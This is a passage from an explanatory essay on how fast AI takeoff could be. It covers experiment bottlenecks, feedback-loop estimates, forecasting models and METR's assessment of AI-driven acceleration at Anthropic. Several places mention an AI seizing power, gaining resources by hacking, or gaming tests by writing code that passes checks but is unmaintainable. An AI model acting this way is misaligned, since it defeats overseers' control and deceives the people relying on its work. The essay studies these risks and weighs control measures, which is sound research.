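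Competition may also smooth out progress in only one field. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* points out that companies in the AI race want to automate AI research above all, and have little reason to automate anything else except to raise money. They quickly find any easy gains in AI research, but in fields they have neglected, such as plumbing or diplomacy, large easy gains could pile up until somebody applies a very good research AI to them. AI would then improve smoothly at AI research and abruptly at nearly everything else, the reverse of what most people hope for from a slow takeoff.

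### Experiments and chips

Research requires experiments as well as ideas. Experiments take time and computing power, and a cleverer researcher can't make a given experiment finish sooner. If AI speeds up only the thinking, experiments will limit how fast research can go.

Amdahl's law gives the size of the limit. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer helps less and less. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

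overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of those days thinking, coding and analysing results, and 10 waiting for experiments to run. AI then speeds up the work that took 90 days.

| Speed-up of the 90 days | Length of the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
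| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 times |
| Without limit | 10 days | 10 times |

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of which are spent thinking. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it could go at most ten times faster. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish it only slightly sooner than one that thinks a hundred times faster.

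But a tenfold speed-up would turn a five-year takeoff into one of six months, which is fast by the definition used here. The takeoff would last more than a year only if experiments made up more than a fifth of the original work. Amdahl's law is therefore a much stronger argument against a takeoff lasting an afternoon than against one lasting a few months.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the 10 days aren't fixed, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power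 as the experts, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much.

If AI's good judgement made the experiments in the example 2.3 times more efficient, they would take a little over four days and the limit would rise from 10 to 23. The estimate of 2.3 could be as low as 1.15 or as high as 4.37, which puts the limit anywhere between about 11 and 44, so experiments would still be a bottleneck.

The time each generation of AI takes to help build a better one also limits the speed of takeoff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that AI's abilities can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero. With Christiano's halving intervals, research would have to double in speed about every three days after six halvings. That is hard to imagine if training and testing a new model takes months.

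Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Suppose every generation takes three months, but the first makes AI twice as good, the second multiplies that by four, and the third by eight. After nine months AI is 64 times as good, even though the generations never got shorter. The argument for worrying about a fast takeoff doesn't require infinite growth, since three or four large steps might be enough.

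### Physical tests

Work in the physical world is slower still. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that people who expect superintelligent AI to invent its way to power within weeks face a dilemma. If most of the ideas an inventor could try are good, intelligence hardly matters, because picking at random would work nearly as well. If most are bad, intelligence matters a lot, but the inventor still has to test the good ones, and intelligence doesn't make the tests run faster.

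An ordinary chemist might have to try 90 compounds to find one that works, while a superintelligent one might have to try only ten. If each trial takes a year, the superintelligent chemist is nine times faster but still needs ten years.

Luuk uses a simple model of this. An agent faces a pool of ideas, of which a share r are useful. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore:

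β + (1 − β) × r

He gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the ideas are useful, the ordinary agent has a 55 percent chance of success and the superintelligent agent has a 95 percent chance, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times faster. If one idea in a hundred is useful, the chances are 10.9 and 90.1 percent, and the superintelligent agent is 8.3 times faster. It can never be more than nine times faster, however rare useful ideas become, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

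In simulations, the superintelligent agent was between 1.8 and 8.9 times faster than the ordinary one. Luuk also tried an agent that always chose the best idea. It finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting but needed 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. In the digital setting, adding ten steps that required approval cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes no time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for approval.

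The ceiling of nine depends on the numbers Luuk chose for intelligence. With a much less capable starting point (a β of 0.0009), the ceiling is 1,000, and the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times faster in practice. The model also assumes that a cleverer agent can't design a quicker test, though real scientists often do. And Luuk counts only minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, so a physical takeoff lasting six months would be slow by his definition but fast by the one used here. Even so, anyone who expects superintelligent AI to have new weapons within a month has to explain how it would test them.

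Luuk makes an important exception for digital work, where trial and error can be very quick. AI research is mostly digital, apart from making the chips, so slow physical tests would do little to stop AI from becoming superintelligent. They would slow what it could do afterwards in medicine, manufacturing or weapons, but they offer little protection if the AI can get what it needs by hacking, or if a catastrophic weapon already exists and the AI only has to get authorisation to use it. Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can read, and building systems that require a slow physical step before anything drastic can happen.

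### Judgement that is hard to train

AI companies can train a model very effectively on tasks that a computer can score quickly and reliably, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. But AI research also requires judgement about which problems are worth solving and whether a better score means a better product, and no quick test measures that. If AI improves more slowly at this judgement, and research can't progress without it, then poor judgement will hold back research even when AI is superhuman at coding.

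Ron Bodkin quantifies this argument in *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing*, a LessWrong post from November 2026. His model divides research into three stages. A company runs small experiments, repeats the best one at full scale, and then finds out whether the result has real value. At the second stage, some of the gain may disappear because what works in a small model doesn't always work in a large one. Bodkin calls the share that survives "transfer". At the third stage, the large model may score better on the company's tests without being more useful, for example by writing code that passes every check but that no engineer can maintain. "Validity" is how well the test scores predict real value.

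Judgement about transfer is fairly easy to train, since the company can run the large model and look at its score. Judgement about validity is harder to train, because somebody has to use the model for real work and notice when it has only learned to game the tests. Bodkin assumes that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgement about transfer by 3 standard deviations, but its judgement about validity by only 0.5. In a normal distribution, a gain of 3 standard deviations would take an average person to about the top one in 740, and a gain of 0.5 to about the top third.

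With these assumptions, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task arrives in February 2029. If judgement about validity improves as fast as judgement about transfer, it arrives in June 2027. That is close to the forecast of the AI Futures Project, whose model Bodkin adapted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, by some point in 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

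The skill improves at a sixth of the speed, but the delay is only 20 months. One reason is that Bodkin measures improvement per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If AI makes research four times faster, even this slow skill improves by 2 standard deviations in a calendar year. The model estimates when top-expert AI will arrive, and a later arrival doesn't mean AI will improve slowly afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that AI lags behind human researchers at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the key 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Human researchers were estimated to agree with it 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 could easily be off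 by ten points either way. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who might be wrong about which research will pay off.

The best reply is that AI research offers plenty of quick tests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) considers the objection that the hard part of improving a score is deciding what to score. He answers that several good measures of general progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that do well on one measure also tend to work elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it is also good at producing images.

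Patel gives a similar answer to the worry about data. He and a student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gain in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in law or medicine, so AI might soon be able to do it too.

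Sherburn's results partly support Patel. The efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, although their final scores show no such acceleration. But Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a score to improve, which is closer to the skill Bodkin expects to improve quickly than to the one he expects to lag. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that AI is now broadly better than experts at finding the experiment that raises a score but worse at deciding whether the score matters. The argument therefore looks plausible, but the 0.5 that produces the 20-month delay is Bodkin's assumption, and nobody has measured it.

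### Slow adoption

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. In their view, AI affects the world only after people turn it into useful products and organisations change how they work. Both steps take a long time, and better AI doesn't make them much faster. They conclude that the effects of AI will spread over decades.

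Electricity is their main example. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, it took nearly forty years for factories' use of electric power to show up clearly in productivity figures. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't save much. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

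Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. After a few experiences like this, a hospital has good reason to wait. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because it could lose games without hurting anyone, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because their mistakes can injure people.

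Many people can also use a technology without using it much. By August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are old. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities, though they call advanced AI transformative and want better evidence about recursive self-improvement.

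Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but say this would not translate directly into economic change. Their argument is strong for hospitals and factories. But an AI company doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own AI for research, and an AI that seizes power doesn't need customers to adopt it first.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky used slow adoption as an argument against Christiano. If people wanted to double world output, he said, they could open their borders and build more houses. But both are mostly illegal, he argued, and houses built by AI would be illegal too. As with his example of vaccines, cleverer AI wouldn't remove the obstacle. The argument from slow adoption conflicts with Christiano's, which requires people to put weaker AI to use quickly, so someone who finds both plausible can't simply add them together as support for a slow takeoff.

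Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI won't become much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, no AI will be able to overcome the obstacles to adoption. Slow adoption would do little to prevent a takeover if AI did become much more capable than people who use it, though it would still protect people's jobs for a while.

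| Argument | Effect on AI capability | Effect on AI's impact |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI comes first | Prevents jumps but doesn't make progress slow | Starts earlier and builds up |
| Experiments and chips | Slows it | Slows it indirectly |
| Physical tests | Little effect on software | Slows new medicines, machines and weapons |
| Judgement that is hard to train | Slows it | Slows it indirectly |
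| Slow adoption | Almost none | Slows it, unless AI can act without permission |

### Naam and Erdil on an intelligence explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but doubts that this feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Based on the best current data, he estimates that it would have to be about five to ten times stronger to do so, let alone to accelerate.

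In its simplest version, such a loop sustains itself only if a 10 percent improvement in AI produces another 10 percent improvement. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, the next improvement is only 1 or 2 percent, and the one after that is a fraction of a percent. The total improvement, including the original 10 percent, is then between 11 and 12.5 percent. AI's help with its own research would be useful, but most progress would still depend on people adding more chips and money.

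Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate dates from September 2026, before the November measurements that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. The feedback loop could also get stronger as AI takes over more of the research, so its strength today isn't a firm guide to the future.

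Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less sceptical than Naam. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he considers a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed stock of chips and data ever more efficiently, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that this will happen, and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Patel summarises his view as about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

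In the same conversation, Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly as research speeds up. This answers people who think those weaknesses will last for decades, but it is a poor answer to Erdil because it assumes the acceleration that Erdil doubts.

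The two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's estimate doesn't support ignoring fast takeoffs. It covers only three years, and even its low end is about the level at which the risk from takeover exceeded the risk from misuse in the earlier invented example.

Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He grants the sceptics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that it can't edit his videos even though it can solve famous mathematical problems. But he argues that AI only has to be good at AI research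 to cause an intelligence explosion. AI research could then make as much progress in a single year as it made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and produce AI that is good at everything else.

This is a good reply to people who judge how likely an intelligence explosion is by how well AI does their own jobs. It doesn't settle Naam's question of whether the loop would sustain itself even if AI did all the research.

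## The arguments for a fast takeoff

The main argument for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement. AI already helps with AI research, and the dispute is over what would happen if it did all of that research. Progress might keep speeding up, or the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them. There are also arguments that AI could improve suddenly without recursive self-improvement.

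### The software feedback loop

"Software" here means everything in an AI system except the chips, including the model's design, training method, data and the tools around it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

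Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up in this second case, even though ideas still get harder to find, because the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed.

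Which of the two cases occurs depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient.

To double efficiency once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. So each doubling takes this long compared with the previous one:

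2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first took a month, the next four would take 22, 15, 11 and 8 days. The infinite series of doublings would take 1 / (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, times as long as the first, so in theory software would become infinitely efficient in about 3.4 months.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement from chips, spending and software together.

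The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that r stays the same throughout.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 54 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 14 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 8 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

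Most of the debate is about whether r is above 1, because that is where the equation starts heading for infinity. For a thousandfold improvement, though, raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 only cuts the time from 14 months to 8. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. If it took six months instead of one, every time in the table would be six times as long, and a thousandfold improvement would take 20 months even with an r of 2. Eth and Davidson put the current doubling time at about six months and guess, as a ballpark figure, that it would fall to a month or two soon after full automation.

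### What stops the loop

At some point, no amount of research could get more out of the same chips, and r would be zero. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think this limit lies just above human ability. The first AI able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation in training than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that efficiency could still improve a lot.

Progress could still stop well short of the physical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several lower ceilings, such as the best neural networks can do, or the best anyone can do with the available training data. It also describes how an explosion might taper off in stages. Progress would accelerate while machines replace people in the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate once nobody can shorten the time between AI generations, and eventually level off.

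Training a new model can take months, which would slow the loop. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next model with ten times as much effective training and still finish in a third of the time. This approach works only while training efficiency keeps improving.

The equation also leaves out gains in intelligence, because it treats better software as a larger number of equally good researchers. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. The equation could underestimate the speed of progress, since companies would also be making each AI smarter, or overestimate it, if the extra copies soon ran out of useful things to do.

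### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. The best-studied case in Forethought's paper is image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

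Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They think r could be up to twice as high once improvements made after the main training are included, and plausibly twice as high again once new abilities that efficiency figures miss are counted. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, which it wouldn't be in a pure software explosion. The adjustments are larger than most of the differences between the measurements, so the final range is mainly a matter of judgement.

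Epoch AI's later estimates have the same problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers to measure research in three fields of AI. Its central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent range was entirely above 1 only for language models, where it ran from 1.07 to 3.2.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature of language models that came largely from image recognition. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Economists designed the underlying equation for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research many times over.

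A second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers. On a logarithmic scale, computing grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. With computing given two thirds of the weight, total research input grew by about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew by about 1.1. This puts r at about 0.96, very close to the threshold of 1.

How a forecast treats computing power matters even more. If two thirds of research input is computing power and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by only 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent. With an r of 1.4, the next doubling needs 64 percent more research, so it takes about 30 percent longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill find that this correction cuts their estimates of r by a factor of three, putting all of them below 1. Whether the correction is right depends on how far AI can get with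 smaller or better experiments, which nobody has settled.

Chan and colleagues leave the correction out of their main calculation. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last and that progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. Their starting point is cautious because it excludes the immediate boost from a huge AI workforce.

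Another of their inputs, the average of Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, is less cautious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume instead that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed, and r stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. Davidson and Eth are also among the paper's 22 authors, so it isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

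*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the size and speed of such an explosion. A reader on LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. This is a fair complaint about how people use such papers, though stating the guesses openly makes them easier to criticise.

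The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research. Today people still do part of it, so an improvement in AI speeds up only part of the work, and an r above 1 wouldn't mean that an explosion has begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. This agrees with Naam's view of the present but leaves open what happens at full automation.

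Together, the estimates make an explosion plausible without making it likely. Most central estimates are above 1 if extra computing power isn't essential to research and below 1 if it is. To test directly whether it is essential, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

### Davidson's 2023 model and its successor

The growth model in Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to quantify the whole process. Davidson first estimated, based on the human brain, how much computation training AGI would take. He then divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more "effective compute" AI would need to do all of them than to do 20 percent of them. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

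For example, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and people working alone would increase effective compute twelvefold a year. They would take about 3.7 years to cross the gap. But in Davidson's model, AI does more and more of the research as effective compute grows, so the later part goes faster. The length of the takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure in advance.

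Davidson's model, with his own settings, originally put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Its weakest part was probably the comparison with the brain, which was a reasonable starting point when AI could do little of the relevant work. Forecasters can now measure directly how well AI does that work.

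The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) keeps Davidson's idea of effective compute but replaces the human brain as the reference point with a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It divides the future into three stages.

| Stage | Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automating coding | Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
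| 2. Automating research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| 3. Intelligence explosion | Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's top researcher by twice as much as that person beats its median researcher |
| 3. Intelligence explosion | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
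| 3. Intelligence explosion | Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they beat the median professional |

In the first stage, the model extends the trend in task length until AI can replace the coders. It adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI gives along the way. Automating coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power to run them, so further speedups in coding help less and less.

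The second stage is therefore about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with better taste gets more out of each experiment. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves after that.

By the third stage, people have nothing left to contribute. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, without more chips. As with r, this depends on whether AI improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the median settings, it does not quite do so, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. But the settings are uncertain, and doublings speed up in 38 percent of the simulations.

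With co-creator Eli Lifland's settings, the takeoff model gave a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The project has since moved its forecasts earlier.

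### Which inputs are judgement

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the most important guesses is how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's coders. Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, asks whether one-month tasks would be enough or whether AI would have to handle hundred-year tasks. The project also guesses that the growth rate of task lengths will rise. If growth is steadily exponential instead, and Kokotajlo's other settings are unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives five years later in the model.

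Less evidence is available for the later stages. The project based its estimate of how quickly AI's taste will improve on how fast AI had moved from ordinary to expert human performance on other measures. It calls the step from research ability to general ability "very rough". Kokotajlo thought the model was the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. He also expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than new evidence about any one input.

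The project's previous model shows how much an unnoticed assumption can matter. It assumed that software progress would never get harder. Correcting this, and reducing the help expected from early AI coders, delayed the predicted date of full coding automation by about two years. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the main assumptions of takeoff models and check their predictions against events, as economists and climate scientists do with their own models. The project found this error itself, but outsiders might find others sooner.

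### Arguments for a sudden jump

The feedback loop works through many small improvements. A sudden jump would need another cause, such as the discovery of a missing insight, AI crossing a threshold, or a large stock of computers suddenly becoming more useful.

Today's AI may lack an ability that one discovery could supply. In late 2025, Kokotajlo suggested two candidates: learning continually on the job, as people do, and learning from far fewer examples. Yudkowsky's point that few genetic changes separate us from chimp-like ancestors supports this possibility.

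A recent discovery sped up AI progress without causing a sudden jump. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Kokotajlo thought a very plausible cause was that companies had begun training models much more heavily by trial and error.

A later discovery might improve AI more abruptly than the transformer did. The transformer's gains are large with a lot of computing power but fairly small with a little. Researchers invented it in 2017, when they had much less computing power, so its benefits appeared gradually as computing power grew. A similar invention made in one of today's data centres could deliver most of its benefit within one training run.

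Yudkowsky's second reason for expecting a jump is that some processes have thresholds, as in his example of the nuclear reactor. A threshold can also make AI suddenly useful even when its underlying ability has improved smoothly. Suppose a job has 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish the job less than 1 percent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 percent right will finish it about 61 percent of the time. To an employer, a useless system would have become useful, although its accuracy on each step had risen by less than one percentage point.

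The main evidence against jumps is that AI performance has improved predictably as companies used more computing power. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties before training it, based on experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. If a small change in scale could turn a chimp-like AI into a human-like one, such predictions should sometimes fail badly.

Some properties of an AI can be predictable even when particular abilities are not. GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, tasks on which GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Smooth scaling is therefore good evidence that making today's kind of AI bigger won't cause a jump in its average performance. It is weaker evidence about particular abilities, and little evidence about an AI built on a new idea.

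### Millions of copies

Spare computing power could turn a modest improvement into a very large one. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained its first fully capable AI researcher can run a great many copies of it.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers AI could match. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens could do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

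This argument assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher needs no more computing power to run than current models, which may not be true at first. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. The jump in research output would also be smaller than one would expect from the number of copies, because the same chips would already have been running slightly weaker AI researchers. The jump would be largest if those weaker systems had been nearly useless, so this argument is strongest when combined with a threshold or a missing insight.

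Kokotajlo suspects that if AGI arrives later, a compute overhang would make the takeoff extremely fast. The first methods to work would also probably waste a lot of computing power, leaving AI researchers easy ways to make them more efficient.

### Continuous and still fast

A takeoff can be fast even if each day's AI is only slightly better than the previous day's. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 56 times as efficient in 90 days. Its daily improvement rises from about 2 percent on the first day to about 15 percent on the ninetieth.

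Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI always comes first would be true throughout those 90 days. But companies and governments would have only a few days to use each version, or learn from its failures, before a much better one replaced it.

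## What measurements of AI research and the economy show

Martin's "somewhat slow" takeoff requires AI abilities to grow over years while people stay in charge. By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether this was happening. At Anthropic, AI appeared to be improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was doing much of the work. In the wider economy, productivity was growing at an ordinary pace.

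### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a laboratory's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work. Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), mentions about fifteen staff interviews and data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

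METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer program or another AI can grade.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

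METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but is substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

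Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

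METR used its access to Anthropic's private figures to disagree with the company. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, but 1.97 is so close to 2 that the public wording seems odd. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

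### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which it trained heavily by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by about the same amount.

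Epoch AI's public data fit the first half of this story. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

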